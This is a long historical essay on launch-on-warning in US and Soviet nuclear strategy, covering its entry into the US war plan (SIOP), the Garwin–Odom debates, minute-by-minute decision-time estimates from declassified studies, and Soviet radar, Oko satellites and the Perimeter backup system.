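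Builder and his colleagues recommended acquiring the technical ability to launch on warning, so that no adversary could assume the missiles would still be in their silos when an attack arrived. They advised against announcing it, because critics would attack the policy as dangerous. They also concluded that saving the ICBMs, the main reason to launch on warning, was not important enough to justify committing the country to launch them. But the equipment and drills that make a launch believable to an opponent also make it easier to launch by mistake.

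On 22 December 1975 President Ford's National Security Council discussed what would happen if the Soviets attacked American missile silos. Secretary of State Kissinger thought such an attack would be very hard to carry out, partly because the United States could launch on warning. He said that Minuteman alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called a launch-on-warning posture dangerous and "accident prone". Kissinger answered that command arrangements could prevent any launch without the president's authority.

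That answer deals with unauthorised launches, but a president who trusts a false report can still authorise a launch by mistake. The 1969 paper written for Kissinger had made the same point. Kissinger and the senior Pentagon officials now wanted to keep Moscow uncertain about launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it did the United States no harm to look irrational to Moscow on this subject.

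The arguments at the meeting, as the Archive summarises them, were about Soviet calculations and presidential control, not the low false-alarm rate of the satellites that had entered service since 1969. Officials needed the satellites to make the threat to launch on warning believable. They valued that threat because they feared for the silos and wanted the Soviets to be unsure.

The Air Force wanted to go further and demonstrate a launch on warning by firing a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California after a report from a DSP satellite. A Pentagon memorandum supporting the plan said the test would "add credibility" to official statements that the United States had the capability, and ease worries about Minuteman's survival. The one drawback its author saw was that Congress might get emotional about the subject again. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, cancelled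 the test, and the National Security Archive suggests that he found it too controversial. The policy of ambiguity also had limits, since a public demonstration would have shown the Soviets that the system worked but made it harder to tell Americans that nobody meant to use it.

### The option enters the SIOP

Harold Brown became secretary of defense in January 1977. A study by his department, dated June 1978, examined ways of modernising the ICBM force, including launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive, the study apparently found that the country already had an operational capability to launch under attack. The analysts thought a credible capability might deter a first strike by making Soviet leaders uncertain, but they did not consider it a workable substitute for making the missiles survivable.

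Their reasons mostly concerned the president. He and his possible successors would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass quickly to a survivor who was properly briefed, which raised constitutional questions. The analysts accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". By 1978 the United States had had DSP satellites for seven years, but its defence analysts still regarded the decision as hurried and did not suggest that satellites would relieve the pressure.

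A wider review of nuclear targeting followed, directed by Leon Sloss, who had doubted Weiss's argument in 1970. It repeated the objections about accidental war and about forcing a president to "use or lose" the missiles when other options were available. It also found that nobody had planned the ICBM force's targets to meet a specific objective, and that striking those targets would kill so many people that the Soviets would probably retaliate against American cities. Yet it recommended a special launch-under-attack option, for ICBMs alone, against a broad range of military and command targets, with as little harm to civilians as the purpose allowed. The Archive doubts that this attempt to limit civilian harm would have saved many lives, because many of the targets were near cities.

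Brown told officials to start carrying out some of the review's recommendations. The instructions described launch under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence", not as a substitute for making the ICBMs less vulnerable. The ICBM option was to be ready in 1981 or 1982, but was to stay out of the war plans until it fitted with the rest of the SIOP.

SIOP-5D, which took effect on 1 October 1979, already contained a launch-under-attack option for Minuteman alone. The published documents do not explain why it appeared so much earlier than Brown had scheduled. SAC may have added the option as a stopgap while the better version was being prepared, which would be consistent with the problems with its targets.

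A week later, William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, set out those faults in *Launch From Under Attack* (Odom, 1979). The title refers to the American option, not the Soviet practice of the same name. Early on 3 October, Odom had been on the telephone during a false report that a submarine-launched missile would land in the sea off Oregon. He described the incident that day in a memorandum, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). On 8 October he asked Brzezinski to persuade Brown to withdraw the option.

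Odom's first objection was that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that ICBMs were under attack, and that the Soviets would very probably attack and disable it. A year earlier, after visiting the Pentagon's command center, he had noted in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (Odom, 1978) that the sensors recorded launches somewhere in the world almost every day, which gave operators vast experience of the sensors' reliability. The two views are compatible, because detecting a launch in peacetime is easier than establishing, during an attack on the sensors themselves, that warheads are heading for missile silos. He also remarked in the memorandum that Carter seemed not to have known about some of the satellites' vulnerabilities.

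Odom's objection to the targets would have held even with perfect warning. The option targeted empty Soviet silos and some conventional military sites, and he could not see what this would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". If the president then ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first attack would destroy many of the second attack's warheads, which planners call fratricide. He also worried that the plan would leak. The government said it wanted to control escalation, and a plan to launch at once would look like an admission that the United States was strategically inferior.

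Silos are poor targets once their missiles are gone, although some missiles might not have been launched. The Sloss review had asked for a broader set of targets. Odom's criticism suggests that the planners had put the quick launch into the SIOP before anyone had worked out its purpose. The National Security Archive thinks his memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

Under Carter's Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), of July 1980, launch on warning was not American policy, but the country was to have "pre-planned options" for launching vulnerable ICBMs that way. Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), of October 1981, was slightly more cautious. It ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning, but it also aimed to leave Soviet planners "with strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. The directive left the SIOP option in place, and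 its position resembles the one Kissinger and Scowcroft had taken in 1975.

SAC convinced Brown that ICBMs alone could not achieve the war plan's objectives, and during the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine-launched missiles to the launch-on-warning option, making it a Major Attack Option, one of the largest attacks in the SIOP. By then the planners also wanted to hit a long list of Soviet targets quickly, which the National Security Archive calls an enduring priority of American war planning. Fear for the silos cannot explain the change, because submarines at sea were in no danger from the incoming ICBMs.

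### Garwin and his critics

Outsiders debated launch under attack mostly without knowing that the SIOP contained it, although hints reached the newspapers in the early 1980s. Its best-known defender was Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised several administrations. In the winter of 1979–80 he published an article in *International Security* on using launch under attack to make up for Minuteman's vulnerability.

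*'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981), written for a magazine of left-wing scientists, summarises Garwin's argument that the United States needed a believable threat to launch in order to deter a first strike. Garwin admitted that some risk of error would remain even with the elaborate safeguards he proposed, but he thought the risk worth taking. He also considered the posture morally better than the alternatives, because missiles kept for launching on warning need not be aimed at Soviet silos and so would give the United States no means of striking first.

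In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), Garwin explained why retaliating against silos would fail anyway. After striking first, the Soviets would have their remaining missiles ready to launch as soon as the United States fired back. American ICBMs would take 30 minutes to reach the silos and submarine missiles 10 or 15, so the Soviet missiles would be gone before they arrived. This supports Odom's complaint about the SIOP option. Because that option aimed at silos, it also lacked the moral advantage that Garwin claimed for his version.

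The most common objection was that launch on warning could start a war by accident. Iklé, who had opposed the posture inside the Ford administration, made this argument in the *Washington Post* in June 1980, weeks after another false alarm. Garwin had already conceded the risk, so the two sides disagreed about how large it was and how likely a Soviet first strike would be without the threat to launch on warning. Both were hard to estimate. Analysts can at least observe the error rate of a warning system that runs every day, although the rate during a crisis might be quite different.

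Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had raised different objections in 1969. He thought launch on warning was technically workable, but said it needed a "preprogrammed President" who would make a terrible decision at incredibly short notice. He also asked what would happen after a small or accidental Soviet attack. Garwin's safeguards could reduce false alarms but would do little about either problem. Perez's plan to hold back most of the missiles partly addressed the problem of a small attack, if the president could learn the attack's size in time.

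A RAND report of August 1979 objected that launching under attack would "give the Soviets control over when our ICBM force was used". The report favored the MX, a new missile that the Air Force hoped to base more safely, because it would leave more choices open. Critics on the left disliked that argument, since it suggested that the Pentagon wanted to save its missiles for fighting a limited nuclear war. But the point about control holds whatever one thinks of limited war, because the timing of a Soviet attack largely determines when the president retaliates under launch on warning, while riding out the attack lets him choose.

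Some opponents thought the problem was overblown. Paul Warnke, who had negotiated with the Soviets for Carter, saw no advantage for an aggressor in trying to destroy less than a third of American strategic forces. Scientific American's *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) argued on technical grounds that the vulnerability of American missiles was exaggerated, because an attacker could not be sure how well such a strike would work. If surviving submarines and bombers already deterred the Soviet Union, launching Minuteman quickly added risk but little deterrence. Weiss had also expected the submarines to do most of the deterring, so his argument is a rather weak reason to launch from the silos, though it does help to counter panic about them.

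Garwin had offered a procedure for launch under attack as a remedy for Minuteman's vulnerability. Steinbruner held that the pressure for launch under attack was a symptom of instability. If he was right, a better launch procedure would not solve the problem, because both sides would still be under pressure to act early as long as each could threaten the other's missiles and command posts.

Even Brown's department was divided. William Perry, his former under secretary for research and engineering, reportedly said in 1981 that he could not discuss launch on warning "without breaking into tears", and that it amounted to handing over the decision to start a third world war. Perry was enthusiastic about military electronics and had served while the option went into the SIOP, though his remark does not show how much he knew about the option.

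Garwin was right that the prospect of a launch might deter an opponent even if nobody intended to order it. But his case is strongest for a capability kept in reserve, and this one cannot stay entirely in reserve, because crews have to train for it, commanders have to rehearse the conference with the president, and the war plan needs a set of targets. Critics worried about how these preparations would affect people in a real crisis. Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, predicted in March 1981 that the United States would never build a fully automatic system and would instead acquire smoother procedures that allowed it to launch under attack in some circumstances, though it already had that option.

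### When did the practice begin?

Bruce Blair's testimony places launch on warning several years before SIOP-5D. Blair, who served on a Minuteman crew from 1972 to 1974, told the National Security Archive that he practised it "a hundred times" as the DSP satellites were becoming operational. He had written to the Archive in 2001 that "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing".

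In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) also describes a night on alert in Montana under Nixon when his crew received an emergency message to prepare to fire. They took out the launch keys and codes and strapped themselves into their chairs to brace for the blast from Soviet warheads. Hundreds of hours in simulators had led them to expect that a launch order would inevitably follow, but none came.

As a launch officer, Blair was well placed to know how quickly crews trained to fire and what their exercises assumed. He was less well placed to know what the president had approved, because crews turn the keys in the same way whether the order comes before a Soviet attack, on warning of one or after the first explosions. He also made his statements decades later, when he was campaigning against the posture. But they are specific and consistent, and they fit SAC's wish in 1968 to shorten its checklists.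 The senior officials who called launch on warning contrary to policy in 1970 may have been describing what they would approve, while SAC was preparing for what it thought it might have to do.

The formal date is firmer, because Burr's 2001 collection of documents included the first official confirmation that a specialised option entered the SIOP in 1979. Until then, a president could still have ordered one of the SIOP's existing attacks before the first Soviet warhead landed, if the warning, the communications and the crews had all worked quickly enough. SIOP-5D added an attack planned specifically for launch on warning.

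The evidence suggests that SAC was drilling for launch on warning by 1972–74, that senior officials were treating it as available by December 1975, and that planners gave it its own option in the war plan in October 1979. Exactly when they considered the capability ready is still classified, and Blair thought it had developed gradually. His link between the drills and the arrival of DSP is the best evidence that satellites changed what the crews did. It does not show that satellites were the reason for adopting launch on warning, since SAC had wanted to fire on warning before the first operational satellite flew, and the government did not add the special option until eight years after that flight.

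## How many minutes were left for a decision?

By the early 1970s SAC's crews were practising launch on warning, so their commanders evidently believed that Minuteman missiles could leave their silos in time. Whether a president could also decide in that time depends on how long every other step took. The fullest published figures come from *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. One volume covers whether the missiles could escape before an attack stopped them.

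### From the order to a safe distance

Once the president had decided, the Pentagon's command center needed four minutes to format the launch order and send it to the missile fields. The crews needed 11 minutes to receive the order, decode it, check that it was genuine and launch. Each missile then had to fly for about two and a half minutes before it was probably safe from an explosion near its base. Together these steps took 17.5 minutes.

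The analysts called the 11 minutes the most surprising of the delays. The Air Force had set it to suit the slowest crews, not the typical one. Each Minuteman squadron had 50 missiles and five launch control centers, and any center could cancel another's launch command. A crew that was still processing the message had to cancel, so the quick crews had to wait for it. The missiles also needed a common starting time so that their warheads would arrive in the planned order and not destroy one another. The Air Force had once allowed six minutes for all this, but some crews could not manage it, so it gave up another five minutes of any warning to get an orderly launch.

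Blair told the National Security Archive that the analysts were mistaken. He said launching a Minuteman took three minutes at most, although 11 may have been the standard in the late 1960s. He is probably right about the period after he joined a crew in 1972. McDonnell Douglas admitted that it lacked detailed information about Minuteman's command system, and the only command and control document in its references is a Boeing report from September 1967, so the two figures may apply to different years.

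### Thirty minutes, less everything else

According to McDonnell Douglas, BMEWS would report a Soviet ICBM attack 12 to 15 minutes after launch, and the new satellites would report it after one and a half to two minutes. The study did not subtract all the delays from an ICBM's flight time, so the calculations in the table below are this reference's own. They assume a 30-minute flight and allow no separate time for assessment, so the remaining minutes have to cover both assessing the attack and deciding how to respond.

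| First warning from | Minutes left if crews take 11 minutes | Minutes left if crews take 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Radar (12 to 15 minutes after launch) | −2.5 to 0.5 | 5.5 to 8.5 |
| Satellite (1.5 to 2 minutes after launch) | 10.5 to 11 | 18.5 to 19 |

The worst case, for example, starts with 30 minutes and subtracts 15 for the radar, 4 for sending the order, 11 for the crews and 2.5 for the flight to safety, leaving a shortfall of 2.5 minutes. If Blair's three minutes also covered sending the order, the figures in the right-hand column rise by up to four minutes.

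With slow crews, radar warning left a president no usable time to decide, but satellite warning left some. With fast crews, radar alone left a few minutes, and satellites more than doubled them. Either faster crews or satellites were enough to create time for a decision, and the other then added to it. The two improvements came close together, and the published dates do not show which was first.

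At the old six-minute standard, radar would have left two and a half to five and a half minutes to decide. A president in the mid-1960s may therefore have had a very short window for launching Minuteman, depending on when the Air Force relaxed its standard. This supports the view that McNamara's Pentagon had reasons other than impossibility for declining to plan on launch on warning.

The naval officer who told the government's arms control advisers that a president might have "about 20 minutes" gave a figure close to the most generous one in the table. But the president would not have been well informed for all of that time. If missile crews needed 11 minutes to carry out an order, he had to give it within 12.5 minutes of the Soviet launch. If they needed three minutes, he had 20.5. Frank Perez of the State Department expected it to take until minute 15 or 20 to establish the size and targets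 of an attack. On his timetable, a president with the slower crews would have had to give the order before he had that information. With the faster crews, he would have had between half a minute and five and a half minutes to decide after receiving it.

Satellites gave an earlier first report of an attack, but the detailed report still came only after radars had tracked the warheads. Faster launch crews let the president decide later, so for a president who wanted the detailed report, a minute saved in the launch center was more useful than a minute saved in detection.

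In *The U.S. ICBM Force*, Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975), the RAND analysts who proposed "launch under attack assessment", estimated a shorter time between order and safety. They thought the Air Force could change its procedures so that Minuteman reached a safe altitude about seven minutes after the president decided, which would have moved the last moment for an order to minute 23. Treating this as a future change seems inconsistent with Blair's claim that crews a year or more earlier already needed no more than three minutes. RAND may have been working from older procedures, or the order may still have taken several minutes to reach the crews.

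### The ten-minute attack

These calculations all assume that the first dangerous warhead comes from an ICBM. In 1971 Soviet submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy a silo, but pindown did not require that accuracy.

A nuclear explosion at very high altitude gives off X-rays that travel far through the thin air. They can vaporise part of a climbing missile's skin and send a shock through the rest, or upset its guidance electronics. A climbing missile is much easier to damage than one in its silo or a warhead on its way down. The X-rays last only microseconds, so the attacker has to keep setting off warheads. McDonnell Douglas calculated that doing this over the Minuteman field in Montana would require three two-megaton explosions every 50 seconds.

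A submarine missile on its normal high arc would take 12 to 14 minutes to reach the northern missile fields. On a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter, it would arrive in 10 to 12 minutes but could not fly as far. The Soviet Union had not tested its main submarine missile on a depressed trajectory, so the shorter time was a forecast of what the missile might do.

The study estimated that Minuteman missiles could be launched about 19 minutes after an attack began, but this included no time for a president to decide. The accompanying table lists the earliest launch at 1,100 seconds, which is the 200 seconds coastal radars needed to report a submarine launch plus 15 minutes to send and execute the order. Warheads on depressed trajectories would have begun exploding over the missile fields at least six minutes before the first Minuteman left.

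Satellite warning and a return to six-minute crews would have cut the 19 minutes to about 11. The analysts still thought escape would be "marginal" against missiles on normal arcs, even if the president reacted instantly. Missiles on depressed trajectories would have arrived too soon for escape. Blair's three-minute crews improve the result, but not by enough. The same subtraction for a 10 to 12 minute attack would have put a president between a minute and a half too late and one minute early. RAND's seven minutes would have left him between one minute and three and a half. Builder and colleagues concluded that launching on attack assessment could save Minuteman from ICBMs but not from submarine missiles.

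McDonnell Douglas found only one sure remedy, which was to keep Soviet submarines at least 500 miles from the American coast, by treaty or by hunting them. This would have given the president about two minutes to decide.

The president would therefore have no time for a decision if every missile had to be clear before the first submarine warhead exploded. But a pindown attack would have required far more submarines than the Soviet Union had in 1970. On assumptions that favoured the attacker, 20 minutes of pindown required 600 one-megaton warheads on submarines close to the American coast. Since a navy can keep only about two-thirds of its submarines on patrol, the Soviet Union would have needed a fleet of 56. It had 12 of the right type in May 1970 and was building eight a year. If Minuteman were somewhat better protected against X-rays than the minimum estimate, it would have needed 225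 submarines, and nearly a third of the missiles would still have got through.

McDonnell Douglas also showed how the United States might launch through a weaker attack. The 200 missiles in Montana could launch one at a time, six seconds apart and in random order, over the 20 minutes of the pindown. Each Soviet explosion would then probably catch no more than three. Some missiles would be lost, but the attacker would need a great many more warheads to stop the rest from escaping.

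If the president is willing to lose some missiles, he can wait for the first explosions, at minute 10 to 12, as proof that the attack is real. With crews that need three minutes, he could still give the order as late as minute 20.5. That leaves eight to ten minutes after the first explosions, less whatever time the staggered launches need. McDonnell Douglas expected warheads to hit coastal targets before Minuteman could launch in any case, and called "launch on warning" to some degree a misnomer. Using explosions as proof of attack resembles Wiesner's bomb alarm of 1959. It works only if the president, or someone with his authority, is still alive and able to reach the crews.

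OTA also doubted pindown when it examined the MX a decade later. The MX was to be more resistant to X-rays, and the attacker would have had to explode hundreds of megatons a minute to hold it down. OTA thought this an unattractive strategy for the Soviet Union, if not an impossible one. SAC's planners had taken the threat seriously in 1968, but they were judging what might happen to their missiles, while these later studies also counted the submarines the Soviet Union would need.

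### Three and a half minutes

Submarine missiles posed a more serious problem for the people and equipment that had to give the order. McDonnell Douglas called the president's reaction the least predictable delay. In a surprise attack, just assembling the leadership and finding out who was in charge "could consume hours". The analysts therefore considered only attacks that followed a crisis, when the president would be somewhere safe and would already have reviewed his options.

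A mid-1981 Pentagon report gave less reason to expect that a crisis would leave more time for a decision. It assessed whether the command system could carry out a launch under attack, both in a surprise attack and with American forces already on full alert. In the full-alert scenario, the attacks on command posts and communications came only three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. The system had to assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order within that time. According to the National Security Archive, the report found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough". It rated the chance of an assured launch as extremely low.

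Three and a half minutes is less than the five to ten that OTA allowed for a submarine missile to reach Washington, possibly because the first warheads would not have had to reach the ground. The shorter figure comes from a secret history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the subject of the National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack*. The history also describes earlier analyses in which high-altitude explosions, and the electromagnetic pulse they send through electrical equipment, paralysed communications and cut warning to as little as seven minutes.

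The report shows that the 19 minutes in the table were available only if the Soviet Union attacked the silos and left the command system alone, and Soviet planners would have had a strong reason to attack the command system too. The report does not prove that the United States could never have launched in time, because it covers particular scenarios and an "assured" launch is a strict standard.

Better sensors could do little about this. In *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981) examined one package of new radars, command aircraft and communications that would have cost $2.4 billion more over ten years than keeping the existing system. They wrote that the added warning systems would give a president more information "but not more time for making a decision". The sums above suggest why. A satellite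 already reported within two minutes of launch, so another sensor could save at most those two minutes.

The other package would have put command posts and radios in trucks that moved around the country undetected, so that someone could still direct the forces weeks after an attack. It would have cost $1.8 billion more than the existing system. Hamre and colleagues pointed out that the same investments could not make the system both faster and longer-lasting. Only the trucks would have given a president a reason to wait, because the main argument for launching early was that he might not be able to launch later.

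### What a president would know, and when

OTA's study of MX basing followed several imaginary attacks minute by minute. OTA warned that it was describing a hypothetical future system, with sensors and aircraft the United States might choose to buy, not the existing launch-under-attack capability. Its timings therefore show what good equipment might have allowed, but are weak evidence about what a president in 1981 could have done.

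In the simplest case, the Soviet Union fires several hundred ICBMs, all at American silos. Satellites count the launches almost at once. About five minutes into the attack, they can show that the warheads are heading for the central United States and not the coasts. By minute 15, radars, aircraft and a sensor sent up on a rocket all indicate that more than 2,000 warheads are heading for the missile fields. The president gives the order at minute 20, and the warheads land at minute 30.

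OTA's timetable gives the president 20 minutes from the first report, but only five after he learns what is under attack. He could decide sooner, but on worse information. Most of the extra time the satellite provides in this timetable is spent collecting facts, which the absorption claim leaves out. The Congressional Research Service reports a similar present-day estimate of less than ten minutes for a president to absorb the information, review the options and choose.

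In a smaller attack, the president might have to choose between very different policies in those five minutes. If 50 Soviet missiles were carrying about 500 warheads towards three of the six Minuteman fields, OTA imagined that he might decide not to launch, because half the force was in no danger. Or he might send 50 warheads against Soviet silos while the embassy in Moscow explained that the response was meant to be limited. He would have had about as long to choose as the Air Force once gave its crews to process a launch order.

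The time to decide shrinks further if the Soviet Union also attacks Washington. At minute 5, sensors show submarine warheads due to hit the city at minute 10. In one version of OTA's scenario, the warheads kill the president, nobody can establish a successor in time and the launch fails. In another, the command posts already have the president on the line at minute 5. He chooses a response, authorises it on condition that Washington is destroyed, and stays on the line until it goes dead. Sensors confirm the explosions at minute 12, and the crew of an airborne command post carries out his order at minute 15. He makes his choice ten minutes before the detailed assessment of the ICBM attack arrives. OTA put the time available for a decision at anywhere from 20 minutes to none.

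This scenario works only if the president can always be reached. OTA noted that he might be travelling abroad or shaking hands in a crowd when the warning came, and that the arrangements for keeping him in contact could be burdensome. It therefore considered what to do if nobody could reach him.

The government could accept that the launch would fail. An attack on Washington would mean total war, and the surviving submarines and bombers might be enough to deter such an attack. Alternatively, the president could decide beforehand how to respond to various kinds of warning, and officers in the airborne command posts would carry out his instructions unless he intervened. These could be in code so that the officers did not know their contents. The instructions could even specify only the probability of each response, and change daily, so that a spy who obtained them would not learn what the United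 States was going to do. OTA mentioned that engineers could wire the whole set of responses directly into the missile force.

A third option was to let the command post crews make the decision. The president could overrule them if he was alive and in contact, and he would have more time to do so if the United States could disarm its missiles in flight. OTA did not recommend any of these arrangements, which it considered matters for the highest political authorities.

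A president who decided in advance how to respond to an attack could take as long as he wanted, but he would have to guess at its circumstances. If he delegated the decision, officers could judge the attack as it happened, but they would be unelected. Either arrangement would make the launch more dependable by removing the president from the decision during the minutes when the warning was meant to help him.

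There was also a way to lengthen the half hour itself. RAND and OTA both considered burying nuclear weapons in the American missile fields and setting them off as Soviet warheads approached. The explosions would throw up dust clouds that would break up warheads arriving at high speed. OTA thought this could hold off a further attack for tens of minutes. RAND estimated that one large explosion would shield about seven silos after five minutes and 13 after ten, but noted that the method would depend critically on high-confidence warning. To gain more time to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons at the Soviet Union, a president would have had to decide within minutes to set them off on American soil.

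In June 1978, in papers sent to Brown with Murray's *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (1978), Brown's analysts objected that a president should not have to decide that fast, although they thought a president could. A few more minutes from a faster crew or an earlier satellite report would not have met that objection.

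## What did the Soviet Union do with its warning systems?

Soviet leaders' time to decide was limited in the same way as American leaders', and their sensors came later and worked less well. By the mid-1980s they had radars around most of their border and satellites monitoring the American missile fields, and most Western observers concluded that they meant to launch on warning. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued for more than twenty years that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Blair thought that launch on warning had become central to Soviet plans. Few relevant Soviet documents are public, so both men's accounts rely heavily on what former officers and designers told them.

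### Radars in 1970, satellites in 1982

The Soviet Union began building its first early-warning radars in 1963–64, at Olenegorsk in the Arctic and Skrunda in Latvia, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). The two radars entered service in August 1970. They faced the routes missiles would take from the United States and from submarines in the Norwegian and North Seas. Their main job was probably to alert the missile defences around Moscow.

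The Soviet Union began building four more radars in 1967–68 and later added another in western Ukraine. The enlarged network went on duty in two stages, in October 1976 and January 1979. Two much bigger radars followed in 1984 and 1985, five years behind schedule.

A third big radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, would have closed a gap in coverage to the north-east. But the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new radars of this kind only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and Krasnoyarsk is deep inland. Soviet officials hoped to pass the radar off as a space-tracking station. In 1989 they admitted the violation and promised to demolish the radar.

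A plan drafted in 1972 called for satellites as well. The system, named Oko, put them in elongated orbits from which they viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on, so that a rising missile appeared against black space. This suited Soviet sensors, which could not pick out a missile against the earth. Each satellite was in the right position for only about six hours a day, so a continuous watch needed at least four. The satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines.

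The early satellites were unreliable. Of the first 13, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983. The military accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, but until 1981 the satellites could not see the operational American missile bases from their orbits. They were probably watching test launches from California. Seven working satellites were in place by 1982, when Oko formally began combat duty, 11 years after the first operational DSP satellite reached orbit. In September 1983, Oko falsely reported an American attack.

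Podvig infers from the system's gaps that it was meant to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Such an attack would have to include ICBMs launched from American soil, so the system did not need to detect the launch of a lone missile or cover the whole ocean.

### Why satellites may have added little time

The American BMEWS radars stood far forward on the route a Soviet missile would take. The Soviet Union had no territory or allies in equivalent places, so its radars stood on its own borders and detected warheads only as they approached their targets.

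Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that this left too little time for a true launch on warning. He writes that satellites could confirm an attack independently but could not increase the time available for a decision. The claim about satellites is puzzling at first, because an American ICBM also needs about half an hour to arrive, and a working Oko satellite should have reported it soon after launch, just as DSP reported Soviet missiles.

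The claim makes sense if Soviet leaders would not have acted on a satellite report alone. If they needed radar to confirm the report, they could not decide until the radars had also detected the missiles. A satellite report at minute two would then be useful mainly for getting people to the telephone. On this reading, geography mattered because Soviet leaders insisted on confirmation. They could have gained many minutes by trusting Oko alone, but its record gave them little reason to.

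Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that satellites gave about a minute more warning than radar. That is hard to believe for an ICBM launched from Montana, which would be out of view of any radar on Soviet soil for much of its flight. It could be about right for a submarine missile launched close to a radar.

Submarine missiles also left the least time to respond. Podvig gives a flight time of 17 to 22 minutes to Moscow, which is longer than OTA's 5 to 10 minutes to Washington because Moscow is farther from the sea. But the first Oko satellites could not detect a submarine launch, so only the radars would have given warning. Podvig says the designers deliberately left out submarine missiles because those missiles alone did not seriously threaten Soviet strategic forces. That had changed by the 1990s, when Blair told Frontline for *Russian Roulette* that American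 Trident submarines were the weapon that most threatened Russian planners.

### The "small civil war"

According to Podvig, the Soviet military gave little thought until the late 1960s to how it would use its strategic missiles. It expected to have enough time during a crisis to get them ready. It assumed that once they were ready, either enough of them would survive an attack or it would fire them first.

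Rival Soviet design bureaus were competing to build the next generation of ICBMs, and each had its own idea of how a nuclear war would go. Their dispute became so bitter that people called it the "small civil war". To settle it, the government set up a high-level commission, which considered launch on warning, rejected it and recommended deep second strike.

This choice determined what the factories built. Missiles that had to survive an attack needed hardened silos. Since many would be lost anyway, it also made sense to put several warheads on each missile, so that the survivors could do enough damage.

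Podvig gives two reasons for the decision besides geography. American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, so Soviet planners were confident that a good part of the force would survive. They also needed to hit fairly few targets in return. The assumption in one Soviet document was that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. American planners, who had a long list of targets to hit quickly, would have regarded losing 85 per cent of a force as a disaster.

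Soviet planners also relied on strategic warning. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, Podvig (2003) describes their firm belief that a "period of tensions" would precede any nuclear war, giving them hours or days to raise the alert and make the forces safer. This made the last half hour less important to them.

### A command that unlocked the missiles

In peacetime, Soviet missile units could not physically carry out a launch order. They first needed what Podvig calls the preliminary command, which opened the communication channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch.

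If the sensors detected an attack, the system classified it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at one or two lower command centres probably checked the report before it reached the General Staff, although the most serious alarms may have been passed on automatically. The General Staff's duty officer then set up a conference call between the political and military leaders. Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and that the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases".

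The General Staff then waited for proof, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to order a launch only after that. Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked on strategic weapons since the 1960s, told Podvig that the leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single explosion, because it could have been an accident.

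Under this procedure, leaders would spend the warning minutes deciding whether to unlock the missiles. The procedure allowed for mistakes, because a false alarm might lead them to send a preliminary command but would not produce the explosions needed for the next step. Wiesner's bomb alarm plan of 1959 had been based on the same idea.

The safeguard was procedural, however. Podvig accepts that the equipment would have allowed a true launch on warning. After sending the preliminary command, leaders could presumably have ordered a launch before anything exploded, so the safeguard depended on their following the plan.

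### Perimeter

If the Soviet Union waited for explosions before retaliating, the first ones might kill everyone entitled to give the order. To reduce this risk, it built backup command centres, extra communication channels and Perimeter, a system of rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, the rockets would broadcast the order directly to the missile silos, bypassing any headquarters that the attack had destroyed. Ryabikhin dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986 and adds that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service.

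The preliminary command also gave authority to at least one reserve command post. According to Podvig, the post could order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter therefore gave Soviet leaders less reason to hurry. They could unlock the forces and wait to see whether the attack was real, knowing that somebody would retaliate if they were killed while waiting.

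Podvig says the system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand never operated automatically, although they often describe it as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s did discuss an automatic mode. They would have switched it on during a crisis and told the Americans, to discourage an attack on Moscow, but the idea did not win enough support. Podvig admits that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. Ryabikhin repeats a report that the system relies on artificial intelligence, but calls it unconfirmed.

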